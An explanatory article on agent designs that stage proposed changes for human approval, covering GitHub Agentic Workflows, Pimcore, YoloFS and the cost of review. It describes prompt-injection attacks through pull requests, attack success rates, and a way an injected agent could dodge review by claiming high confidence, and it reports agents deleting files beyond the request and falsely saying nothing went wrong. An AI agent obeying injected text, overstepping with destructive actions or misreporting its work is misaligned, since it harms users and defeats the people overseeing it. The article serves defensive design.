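# AI agents that propose changes and wait for human approval

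## What a propose-not-execute design is

In a propose-not-execute design, an AI agent can propose changes but cannot make them. The agent records each proposed change, which is held until a person approves or rejects it, and a separate program carries out the approved changes. The design matters most for agents that read material from strangers, such as code contributions, bug reports or incoming documents, because whoever wrote the material gains some influence over what the agent does.

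An agent, in this sense, is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as file editors, shells and web services. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model takes text in, produces text out and stops. It can request a tool in a structured format, but it cannot run the tool. The harness, the program around the model, receives the request (a tool call), runs the matching function and returns the result to the model. Every agent therefore already separates requesting an action from performing it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists among a harness's parts a permission model, the rules for which actions run automatically, which need approval and which are prohibited. A propose-not-execute design puts a person's decision between the request and the action, and has a different program perform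 the action.

### A pull request from a stranger

Suppose a stranger to an open-source project on GitHub opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a description and a discussion thread. The change adds a function that checks dates. The project runs a reviewing agent, which reads other people's work and proposes changes in response. The agent finds that the new function accepts 29 February 1900, a date that never existed because 1900 was not a leap year. It outputs a request to post a comment explaining the bug, add the label "needs tests", and fix the one file that contains the function.

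The pull request is untrusted work, meaning the agent must read it although nobody has vouched for its author or content. The three actions are side effects, which are changes or disclosures outside the agent's own workspace. Pushing a correction to the contributor's branch is a side effect, but correcting a private copy of the file isn't. Disclosures count because a comment containing a password does damage even if no code changes. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) includes more serious examples, such as financial operations, changes to production infrastructure and the movement of physical devices.

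People can already run something close to the example. GitHub Agentic Workflows is GitHub's system for running AI agents on code repositories. GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance includes a workflow called Repo Assist, which runs on every new issue or pull request, including those from untrusted users. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists commenting, labelling and pushing to a pull request's branch as operations that a workflow's author must declare in advance. The default limits are one comment, five labelling calls and one push.

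### The four parts

The first part is an agent with read-only access. It can read the repository and the discussion, copy the code into its workspace, edit the copy and run tests there. It has no credential (a password, key or token that lets a program act on a system) that would let it post or push anything. *Parallax* (2026) states the principle: "The system that reasons about actions must be structurally unable to execute them." In GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent runs in its own container, and a separate proxy holds even the token for reaching the language model. A firewall restricts which sites the agent can contact. A read-only agent needs this restriction because a request for a web page can also send out a secret.

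The agent's three requests go to the staging area, where they wait as proposals without affecting the real system. A proposal is a record of a change that a person can inspect and a program can later apply. The three proposals here are the text of the comment, the name of the label, and a patch showing which lines of the file would be removed and which would replace them. At this point, the contributor sees nothing new on the pull request.

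The next part is the approval gate, an enforced check that prevents a proposal from being applied without a valid approval. One of the project's maintainers is the human approver. She approves the comment and the label but rejects the fix, because she would rather the contributor made it. An instruction telling the agent to wait for permission does not count as a gate, because the agent may not follow it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) requires approval gates to hold even when the model obeys instructions embedded in the material it has read, and forbids the agent to get around a refusal through another tool or agent. It also turns the requirement into two routine software tests. One checks that the run halts before any side effect, and the other checks that a simulated approval and a simulated rejection each lead to the correct outcome.

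The last component is the executor, which holds the credentials and applies approved proposals. It posts the comment and adds the label, but does not apply the rejected patch. Applying a staged change to the real system is called committing it, in a wider sense than the programmer's "commit", which records a version of some files. *Faramesh* (2026) makes the same division, describing a proposal as reversible and untrusted, authorisation as having no side effects of its own, and execution as the only irreversible step.

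A propose-not-execute design differs from the usual arrangement mainly in who holds the credentials. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes conventional tool-calling systems as ones in which the agent has the credentials and acts directly. In the paper's alternative, the agent collects signed evidence that the conditions for an action hold and presents it to a hub that refuses by default. The hub then either performs the action itself or issues a narrow, signed permission token. The agent stays out of execution entirely only when the hub performs the action.

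GitHub's *Security Architecture* claims that, with this separation, "even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify repository state." That seems right, with two qualifications. The protection depends on the isolation between components, and GitHub warns that a flaw in the firewall or the container software, or a badly assigned permission, could undo it. A compromised agent also still writes the proposals, so it could change the repository indirectly by persuading a reviewer to approve a harmful one.

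GitHub's system has all four parts but doesn't require a human approver. By default, software filters and a second AI agent examine the staged output, and GitHub notes that configured outputs may then publish content or even merge pull requests automatically. A team that wants a human approver has to add one. GitHub offers a setting that pauses the job until a designated reviewer approves, and the platform enforces the pause outside any workflow logic the agent could influence.

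### How untrusted work does harm

Untrusted work can mislead an agent without any malicious intent, simply by being wrong. Suppose the project's date function was correct, but the contributor left an outdated comment above it saying that every year divisible by four is a leap year. An agent that relies on the comment may propose a "fix" that breaks working code. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that stale comments, misleading names and inconsistent documentation can steer a model's reviews and repairs as well as the code it writes. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports a direct test in which bug-fixing models received code with comments generated from the buggy version. Those comments gave no useful guidance and could hinder the repair, because they described the faulty behaviour as if it were intended.

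The material an agent reads can also contain a prompt injection, which is text that steers the agent away from its user's instructions. In the example, the pull request's description might contain a passage addressed to whatever AI tool processes it. GitHub gives leaked credentials as the typical danger. An injected agent with broad access could search its environment for secrets and publish them in an ordinary-looking public comment. Even without access to secrets, the agent could flood the project with pointless issues or post objectionable links.

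GitHub describes an agent as dangerous when it has private data, untrusted content and outbound access all at once. A reviewing agent needs the untrusted content, because its job is to read strangers' work. On public repositories, GitHub's system normally hides material written by anyone who is not an owner, member or collaborator, but that filter would hide the pull request the agent is there to review. GitHub tells people who write triage workflows to switch the filter off, because those workflows need everyone's content. The read-only agent and the staging area therefore restrict the other two, private data and outbound access.

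One advantage of holding changes for approval is that the maintainer can reject a bad patch without knowing whether a careless comment or a deliberate instruction produced it. A detector built to find injected instructions wouldn't catch the careless comment, because it contains none. But the maintainer still has to notice that the patch is bad, and the comment that misled the agent may well mislead her too.

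### What has already happened when the person decides

Several other designs also involve a person in overseeing an agent's actions, and product descriptions tend to call them all "human in the loop". They differ in what the agent has already done by the time the person decides.

| Design | When the person decides | What has already happened in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Propose-not-execute | After the agent has prepared its proposals | The agent has read the pull request and edited its own copy; the project is unchanged |
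| Permission prompt for each call | Partway through, at each tool call that needs approval | Every earlier call has run, perhaps including the comment, with the fix still unwritten |
| Sandbox | Before the start, when setting the limits | Nothing, and there is no particular action to judge yet |
| Undo after the fact | After the actions | The comment, label and fix are all in place, and people may have read the comment |
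| Watching a running agent | Whenever the watcher notices a problem | Whatever the agent did before the watcher stepped in |

The most similar design is the permission prompt, which asks a person to approve one tool call while the agent waits. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask for approval at runtime. They note that one coding request can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command and outside call, which can cause approval fatigue (the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests). A second weakness, less often mentioned, is that the person judges each step without seeing where the steps lead. In the example, she would have to allow the comment before knowing whether the agent's diagnosis holds up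 when it attempts a fix.

The distinction between permission prompts and proposals is not always sharp. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the term "approval gate" for a scheme that sorts individual actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then blocks some, allows others and sends the rest to a person. Such a gate can apply to single calls or to a finished set of proposals. With an ordinary permission prompt, however, the harness runs the call as soon as the user agrees, and the agent continues from the changed state.

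A sandbox, by contrast, is a boundary around what the agent's programs can reach. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* distinguishes it from permissions, which determine what the agent may do inside the boundary without asking, and points out that either can fail while the other works. A sandbox's protection depends on where the boundary is set. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox configured so broadly that it gave the agent write access to production during a development task. Even a well-configured sandbox can only block all comments, including useful ones, or let comments through regardless of what they contain. Propose-not-execute designs still use sandboxes to confine the agent, but they add a way for its changes to leave the sandbox through the approval gate.

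Undo, unlike approval, takes effect after the agent acts. The system saves the earlier state beforehand and restores it if someone objects. That can recover an edited file, but it cannot make a leaked password secret again. *Parallax* uses both methods, checking actions before they run and saving the state before destructive ones. Staging does not automatically provide undo. GitHub lets one staged operation depend on the success of another, but if the later operation fails, the system does not roll back the earlier one.

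Supervising an agent while it runs works only if someone notices a problem in time and the intervention takes effect. GitHub's system also allows this, by opening a discussion thread when a run begins and instructing the agent to read user comments there that contain the word "steer". These comments are useful for redirecting work but are a weak safeguard on their own, because they reach the agent as more text, and an agent already diverted by injected instructions may not act on them. Because the system also stages the agent's writes, a missed correction leads to a bad proposal but no immediate damage.

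### Older practices, and an example from content editing

The propose-not-execute design predates AI. In a pull request, a contributor without write access prepares a change on a separate copy, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. The stranger in the running example already works under that rule, and the design applies it to the reviewing agent too. Banks have long used a similar rule for payments, often called "maker-checker" or "four eyes", where one employee enters a payment and a different employee has to release it. In computer security, the closest ancestor is privilege separation, which splits a program so that the part exposed to attackers lacks the power to do damage. *Parallax* cites its use in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, as the precedent for its own architecture.

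The pattern is also used outside programming. Companies use Pimcore to manage product data, images and web pages, and Pimcore's *HITL Proposals* (short for "human in the loop") describes how an agent edits that material. Suppose an editor asks the agent to correct a product's weight. The agent calls a tool that checks the change and stores it on the server without applying it. A card then appears in the editor's chat with buttons to view, approve or reject the change. The detailed view shows the current and proposed values side by side. The editor can also type a correction, and the agent then prepares a new proposal. If the editor approves, the server fetches the stored change, checks again that the editor has permission and that nobody has altered the record in the meantime, and then writes the new weight.

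Pimcore also ships tools that let an agent write directly, without approval, but recommends them only for tightly scoped automation. An administrator chooses the mode by granting the agent one group of tools or the other. An agent that has only the proposing tools for product data cannot change that data without approval. If it also has the direct-writing tools, it can change a product's weight without an editor's approval, even if its instructions tell it to ask first.

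## Why side effects are held back until approval

Waiting for approval slows an agent down, and most of the changes it proposes would have done no damage. The argument for waiting anyway has four premises:

1. Agents that read untrusted work sometimes propose harmful changes.
2. They often do not notice the harm.
3. Some of the effects are impossible to undo.
4. A person who looks beforehand catches enough of the harmful changes to repay the delay.

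The argument for holding back side effects needs all four premises. An agent that noticed the damage it caused could stop and repair it, and if every effect were reversible, a person could review the changes afterwards instead of approving them first. The hardest premise to establish is that people catch enough problems, because how many is enough depends on trade-offs that differ between projects.

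### 290 reports of agents misusing files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* as the first systematic study of how agents misuse files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without asking for approval.) They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub issues supplied 205 of them, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

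Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a working attack, and 83 describe a flaw that nobody had shown to cause harm. The study's figures on damage come from the 207 reports of harm or working attacks, and its figures on causes come from all 290. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

| Where a cause lay | Reports, out of 290 | What went wrong |
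|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | It took an action the user did not intend (130), failed to follow the user's instructions (56) or followed a prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Its safeguards failed (147), or its fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task (130) |
| User review | 105 | The user had turned approval off (80), or the prompt did not show what the command would do (31) |

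The counts overlap because one loss can have several causes. In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Many of the harness failures came from rules that covered too little. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools but not the shell, so an agent that could not delete a file with those tools could delete it with a shell command.

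The study cannot give a failure rate because it relies on public reports. People write up their losses, and nobody counted the sessions where nothing went wrong. The study also cannot rank products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appears in 97 reports, more than any other harness, but that may only mean that more people use it.

### How often agents propose something harmful

The model followed injected instructions in only 21 of the 290 reports. Far more often, it mishandled an ordinary request. One agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Another, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. The study therefore supports the claim that agents make harmful changes more strongly than the claim that injected instructions cause them.

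Better evidence about material written by strangers comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Contestants controlled one piece of material that an agent would read, such as a code comment, a configuration file or a pull request description, and used it to try to make the agent take a specific harmful action. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

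These rates are probably higher than a single real attack would achieve. Contestants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew which action to aim for, so the researchers call their results an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn. An attacker on an open-source project knows less but can try again by opening another pull request. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and that 15 attempts raised the success rate to 20.0%. For Claude Opus 5, the rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%.

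Results for browser agents come closer to refuting the premise. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic was testing its own product, so the result calls for some caution. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Safeguards outside the model also reduce successful attacks, from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5% for the older Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

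The case for holding back side effects until approval assumes only that agents sometimes propose harmful changes. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not prevent all of these, because agents also misread benign material and misjudge plain requests.

### How often the agent misses the harm

Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 21%, it recognised the harm and apologised. In the remaining 11%, it gave a false account, for example by making up test results. One agent said "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The 68% figure probably overstates the problem, since users have little to report when an agent spots its mistake and fixes it at once.

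An experiment in the same paper suggests why agents miss so much. The researchers built 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as one that checks code style or packages a program, also destroyed files. Claude Code, running normally, failed on ten of them. In the other, it took the program apart before running it and asked the user what to do. The researchers then ran Claude Code on YoloFS, their experimental file system, which holds changes back and lists them for the agent after each command. With that list, the agent spotted and reversed the damage in eight of the 11.

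The agent could often recognise damage once it saw it, but an agent can't tell from a command's name what the command does to files. In the other three projects, the damage looked like part of the job. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and Claude Code noted the deletion but treated it as normal. No project had more than 41 lines of code, and the researchers gave the list to only one model. The experiment shows that agents can catch their own damage this way, but not how often they would in a large project.

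Better information would therefore weaken this premise but probably not remove it. Attackers also try to keep the user from noticing. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack generally counted as a success only if the agent's final message gave the user no hint of it.

### Which effects nobody can undo

Among Zhong and colleagues' reports with a known outcome, 40% ended in a loss the user could not recover (23% total, 17% partial). Recovery was easy in 31% and took substantial effort in 29%. People who restore a file in a minute seldom post about it, so the unrecoverable share of all agent mistakes is presumably lower.

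Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by its customers' agents appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. This is compatible with the 40% figure, which is a share of reported damage, because the 0.8% is a share of all actions, most of them harmless. The 0.8% is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and saw each one in isolation, so the classification could not account for harmless-looking calls that completed a damaging sequence. But if the figure is even close, irreversibility is a reason to require a person's decision for only a small share of actions.

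Whether an action needs approval depends partly on whether someone can reverse it and whether it sends anything off the machine. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a strict standard for reversibility. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever acted must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

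They sort actions into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). R1 actions meet the standard for exact restoration. R2 covers actions that a further step can make good at a known, limited cost, and R3 those that are hard to recover from, for instance because a person or an outside process has to step in. The two questions give a coarser sorting, which is easier to try on particular cases:

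| Action | Can someone reverse it? | Does anything leave the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a private copy of a file | Yes | No |
| Deleting an uncommitted file | Only if a copy exists elsewhere | No |
| Reading a secret | No | Yes, if the model runs on a remote service |
| Sending an email | No | Yes |
| Opening a public issue | The page, but not what people have read | Yes |

A file is "uncommitted" when Git, the usual version-control program, has no record of its latest contents. Whether deleting it can be undone depends more on the surrounding system than on the deletion itself. If the system copies every file before the agent can delete it, the deletion is only a minor nuisance.

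Copies needed for recovery have to be out of the agent's reach. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case from September 2026, known only from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer told an agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. While cleaning up, the agent followed folders that pointed to other locations and deleted about 48,000 live files, along with the stored contents and history that Git needed to restore them. The agent noticed and told the developer at once, but it was too late to help.

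Restoring a copy can also do damage. In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited one paragraph of a file and someone else then edited another. Restoring the whole file to its state before the agent's edit erased the other person's work in all four variants of the test. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits fell on the same line, the merging procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

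Reading a secret changes nothing on disk, so a rule that covers only changes would let it through. Zhong and colleagues argue that a system must block such reads beforehand, since an agent cannot unread a secret. *Revisable by Design* (2026) seems to disagree, holding that the agent's context, the text the model is working from, is always reversible because the system can delete text from it. Both points are partly right. Deleting the secret stops the agent from repeating it later, but does not recall anything already sent. If a remote company runs the model, the next request sends the secret to that company. The owner can change a leaked password to make it useless, but has no similar remedy for a leaked medical record.

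This case also shows a limit of judging actions one at a time, since much of the danger in a read comes from what the agent sends afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once an agent has read data, requires approval for any call that could send something out, unless the destination is on an allowed list. They applied it to recorded runs of a Claude model and looked at 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The rule would have paused all 29 actions, against 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished only reads from writes. It would have required 1,904 approvals in 1,209 harmless runs, nine more than the simpler rule. But the entire gain came from treating web page fetches as possible leaks, and the replay cannot show what an approver would have decided.

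Sending an email is the clearest case for approval beforehand. A mail service that lets people cancel a message for a few seconds is in effect staging it for that time, and the sender cannot take it back afterwards. *Parallax* uses undo but still recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems.

Opening a public issue is less reversible than it looks, because people may read or copy the page before the project takes it down. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that undo should refer to consequences, since reverting a local file, for example, does not retract a release. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. If a notification is only a by-product, they class the action by the change itself. Under their scheme, the reviewing agent's comment on the stranger's pull request is irreversible but its "needs tests"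 label is not, even if both trigger a notification.

The paper acknowledges that this boundary needs clearer guidance, and its own check supports this. Sufi, working with AI suggestions, rated 148 tools. His ratings matched the project's draft classes for 75 tools and were more severe for 67. A team classifying its own agent's actions can expect similar disagreements.

### Letting the agent act and undoing the damage

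The main alternative to prior approval is to let the agent act and have a person check the result. *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than the code that would produce it. Its system carried out the agent's actions immediately, relying on undo where possible and otherwise on limits to the damage the agent could do.

For calls to web services, GoEx looked up the reverse call in a table and used a language model to write one if the table had no match. The reverse is not always obvious. To take back Slack messages, for instance, the system has to delete the right number of them. Patil and colleagues acknowledged that a model-written undo is not guaranteed to work. To limit the model to at most one error, they recorded whether each reversal had worked and made that record available to later runs. Developers who needed certainty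 could fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to those calls.

GoEx could give firmer guarantees for databases and files. It could group database changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, and hold it open until the user accepted it or rolled it back. For files, GoEx used Git, which covers only the directory it has been set up to track. In both cases, GoEx could instead use a reversal written by a model, which it first tested in an isolated container.

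The transaction option is a staging area, since nothing becomes permanent until the user decides. The limits on damage resemble an approval gate that always refuses the blocked actions. GoEx's example is an agent that may read email but not send it, which is safe but doesn't help someone who wants replies written and sent. Approval before an action and review after it are therefore more similar than they sound, and they differ mainly in how they handle actions that take effect immediately.

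GoEx's approach works better when actions are frequent, private and exactly reversible, such as edits to local files. Asking before every edit would have the drawbacks of permission prompts. Propose-not-execute designs gain much of the same advantage by letting the agent act freely on its own copy of the files. Like a GoEx user, the maintainer in the earlier example can judge a finished result, because she sees the patch and its test results before deciding.

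Undo cannot work where the effect reaches someone outside, as Patil and colleagues concede for email. They also accept that for some work, such as an audit report, checking the process may be better than checking the result. Undo also requires somebody to notice the harm while it can still be reversed. In Zhong and colleagues' reports with known user awareness, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The cases users never noticed typically involved silent theft of credentials and were reported by security researchers. Since users who notice nothing file no reports, the real share of unnoticed harm could be larger.

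Undo is also still uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### When a review repays its cost

None of this shows that a person should look at every proposal. A gate pays for itself when

(chance of harm) × (share caught) × (loss) > cost of one review.

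The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. Suppose that 0.5% of proposals are harmful and that a review costs $1, or about a minute of someone's time at $60 an hour. These figures and the losses and catch rates below are invented.

| Loss from one harmful change | Saved per review if the approver catches 80% | Saved per review if she catches 15% |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $40.00 | $7.50 |
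| $100 | $0.40 | $0.075 |

With $10,000 at stake, the review pays at either catch rate, and would pay even if the approver caught just over 2% of the harmful changes. With $100 at stake, it never pays, since even a perfect approver would save only 50 cents per review. Between those amounts, the result depends on the catch rate. The loss has to exceed $250 for the review to pay at the 80% rate, and about $1,333 at the 15% rate.

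An approval gate can save more money than it costs and still miss most of the harm. Suppose five out of 1,000 proposals are harmful, and each would cost $10,000 if carried out. Without review, the project would lose $50,000. An approver who catches 15% of harmful proposals prevents $7,500 of those losses on average, and the reviews cost $1,000, but the remaining harmful proposals still cost the project $42,500. A team that relies on the gate as its main protection therefore needs a much higher catch rate than one that only needs the savings to cover the cost of review.

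The loss in the formula should be whatever remains after the action is undone. If an agent wrecks a $10,000 data set and someone can restore it in an hour, the loss is closer to $60, and the review is no longer worthwhile. Review still makes sense for an email containing customer records, which can't be undone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly concludes that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it should get beforehand. The cost of review in the formula should also include the losses from delaying good changes and sometimes rejecting them.

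The formula also wrongly treats its terms as independent. Attackers will prefer to submit changes that look harmless, so the catch rate for attacks may be well below the rate for honest mistakes. The catch rate also depends on what the approver sees and how many requests she has already answered. If the gate sends her every $100 change, reviewing each one costs more than a dollar, because she gives less attention to the $10,000 changes. Some people stop looking altogether, as the users had in the 80 reports where approval was off.

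Requiring approval less often also has a drawback. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, a rule that required approval only for high-severity actions cut the approvals in harmless runs to 1,087, from 1,895 under the simple read-or-write rule, but it paused only nine of the 29 attacks instead of 18.

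## How a staging area holds proposed changes

When an agent asks to post a comment, the harness has to return something before the agent can continue. If a person has not approved the comment yet, the harness has three options. It can make the agent wait for the decision, record the request and let the agent continue, or let the agent make the change in a copy of the real system.

| Method | What the agent gets back | What happens on approval |
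|---|---|---|
| Pause at the call | Nothing until someone decides, then the real result or a refusal | The harness runs the call |
| Record the operation | A receipt for the request | The executor carries out the recorded operation |
| Work on a copy | A result, as if the change were real | The executor applies the difference between the copy and the original |

An ordinary permission prompt pauses the agent at the call until someone answers. The agent then gets the true result and can build on it. Recording the call instead lets the agent finish its whole task without waiting, but it doesn't learn during the run whether the operation worked. Working on a copy gives the agent the most realistic picture, since it can read back its own changes and test them. A folder of files is easy to copy, but a website that other people are using at the same time is hard to copy.

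A system can combine separate copies, a staging area and pauses for approval. In the running example, the reviewing agent corrects the date function in its own copy of the repository and runs the tests there, while its comment and label go into the staging area as records. A pause suits actions that take effect immediately, such as reading a password file.

### How GitHub records operations

GitHub Agentic Workflows mainly records operations. Before the agent runs, the workflow's author lists the operations the agent may request. GitHub then compiles the workflow into separate stages. For each stage, the compiler sets the permissions, the data the stage produces, and which later stages may use that data.

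The agent's stage has read-only access. Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach is harder, because a coding agent needs the compilers and other programs installed on the machine. As a compromise, GitHub makes the machine's disk visible but read-only and covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent can then run the installed programs without seeing the contents of the covered folders. If a workflow writes to an outside service such as the issue tracker Jira, GitHub gives that service's key only to the later job that writes to it.

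When the agent asks to post its comment, the request goes to a small server running beside it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) has this server check the request's format and append it to a file, one request per line. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools.) The server has no access to GitHub's interface for making changes, so an attacker who took it over still could not use it to post the comment. In simplified form, the recorded line might look like this:

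```
{"type": "add_comment", "item_number": 123, "body": "This accepts 29 February 1900, which never existed."}
```

The agent gets back an identifier, which confirms only that the server has recorded the request. Agents often make a first call just to try out a tool, but every call the server accepts is a real request that a later job may publish. GitHub therefore rejects comments that are obvious placeholders, such as "test", and the agent can then submit the comment it meant to write.

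GitHub blocks undeclared operations, and workflow authors can also restrict the ones they declare. Unless the author allows other targets, an agent can comment only on the item that started the run, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection while reviewing one pull request cannot comment on others. A comment can contain at most 50 links by default. Because some projects use labels to start other workflows, authors can also list label patterns to allow or block, and GitHub checks the blocked patterns first.

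These limits do not depend on judging what the agent wrote, so they work even against an injected agent, but they also do not filter out bad comments. The specification accepts that an agent may still produce plausible but unsuitable content within its limits.

After the agent exits, software filters check the text of each request for secrets, replace links to unlisted sites with "(redacted)", and remove hidden comments, which a web page does not display but another agent might read. They also disable mentions that would notify people unconnected with the project or the discussion. A separate job then gives the recorded requests, the patch and the original instructions to a second AI agent, which returns a pass or a fail. According to GitHub, this agent uses the same AI engine as the first by default, with instructions to look for threats. A fail stops the workflow before it writes anything.

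If the requests pass, another job carries them out. It has only the permissions its operations need, so a job that only creates issues cannot push code. Under the specification, requests can reach this job only as a stored file attached to the run, not through environment variables, network connections or shared disks, because stored files leave a record and make tampering evident.

For code changes, the system combines this method with a copy of the repository. The agent edits files in its own checkout, and the system exports the edits as a patch. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the job with write permission then fetches the latest version of the target branch, applies the patch to a new branch and opens a pull request.

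The stored requests remain available after the run ends. If the final job fails or never starts, someone with admin or maintain access can replay them later. GitHub lists a block by the threat check as one reason for a replay, so the same procedure can retry after a network error or override a security decision. Whoever replays the requests needs to know whether an error or the threat check stopped them.

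### Which of GitHub's writes wait for a person

GitHub calls these recorded operations "safe outputs" and defines them as "pre-approved actions". A person approves them while writing the workflow, before the agent has read anything, and approves a type of action rather than a particular comment or patch. The reason, according to the specification, is that manual approval gates create bottlenecks and defeat the purpose of automation.

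GitHub's documentation describes these outcomes once a request has passed the automated checks:

| Write | What GitHub does |
|---|---|
| Comment, label or new issue | Publishes it |
| Push to an existing pull request's branch | Pushes it, leaving the merge as a separate step |
| New code change | Opens a draft pull request, which waits for a person unless the author has set up automatic merging |
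| Change to a protected file | Refuses it, or opens an issue for a person to review if the author chose that |
| Merge (experimental) | Merges without a further decision if the author enabled this and the project's policy checks pass |
| Any of these, with required reviewers set | Holds the job until a reviewer approves |

By default, then, a person must approve new code but not comments, even though version control makes code fairly easy to undo and people may read a comment before anyone objects to it. In the running example, GitHub would post the reviewing agent's comment without asking the maintainer. That is defensible if the comments are useful and the occasional bad one does little damage. A workflow's author can also bypass the recorded operations by giving the workflow direct write permissions. GitHub treats these permissions as a separate trust boundary and recommends pull requests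 for proposing code.

Protected files include security settings, instruction files for AI agents, and lists of the outside packages a project uses. GitHub also protects common documents such as the README, because agents often read them as context. A change to one of these files could influence every later run, including runs by agents that never saw the original untrusted work.

Anyone who lets an agent review pull requests should restrict the kind of review it can submit. Otherwise, the agent can approve a pull request, and the project's rules determine whether that approval counts towards a merge. GitHub recommends limiting automated reviews to comments.

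Requiring reviewers for the final job turns GitHub's system into a propose-not-execute design with a human approver, but the pause applies to the whole job rather than to each request in it. The maintainer in the example wanted to accept the comment and the label but reject the patch. With this setting alone, she would have to approve or reject all three together.

GitHub may be moving towards separate decisions for small changes. According to a third-party commentary, *Agent approvals improve workflow control, not security boundaries* (2026), GitHub released a public preview on 23 July 2026 that lets automations attach a rationale and a confidence level to changes such as labels, assignees and issue closures. Uncertain changes can go to a person for review. In GitHub's format for labels, the agent supplies the confidence rating, so an agent compromised by prompt injection could presumably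 avoid this review by reporting high confidence.

GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a preview setting in which a workflow runs and displays each comment or pull request it would have created, but skips every write. This is useful for trying out a new workflow, but the name is misleading because nothing is held for approval. To post the comments, the user has to turn the mode off and run the workflow again, and the agent may then write something different from the preview.

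### How YoloFS works on a copy

YoloFS, the experimental file system built by Zhong and colleagues, lets the agent run commands and see their results while the real disk stays as it was. Copying the whole disk beforehand would be slow, so YoloFS copies only the files whose contents the agent changes. It keeps track of everything with three structures:

- The file store holds the contents of each file the agent has created or changed. The files in it have numbers instead of names.
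- The map says what the agent should find at each path (a file's location, such as `a/x`). A path can point to a numbered file in the store, to a file on the real disk, or to nothing if the agent deleted it. Where the map has no entry, the agent sees the real file.
- The journal lists every change to the map in order, and YoloFS only ever adds to it.

Zhong and colleagues give an example with a folder `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`. The agent rewrites `x`, deletes `y`, renames `x` to `y`, and then moves the folder.

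| What the agent does | What changes in the map |
|---|---|
| Empties `a/x` to rewrite it | `a/x` points to stored file 1, which is empty |
| Writes new text | Nothing, because the text goes straight into stored file 1 |
| Deletes `a/y` | `a/y` points to nothing |
| Renames `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` points to stored file 1, and `a/x` points to nothing |
| Creates a folder `c` | `c` points to stored item 2, an empty folder |
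| Renames `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` points to the real folder `a`, the entries for `x` and `y` move with it, and `a` points to nothing |

The agent now finds a folder `c/b` containing `z` and a `y` with the new text. On the real disk, folder `a` still has its three original files. YoloFS moved the folder without copying any files, however large, and never copied `z` because its contents did not change. At review, the user sees that `a` became `c/b`, that `x` is gone and that `y` has changed.

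After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal. If the agent later edits a file already in the store, YoloFS writes the new version under a new number and keeps the old one. The agent can therefore return to the state at any marker. Going back does not erase what came afterwards, so the agent can reverse its decision, and the user can inspect the changes it abandoned.

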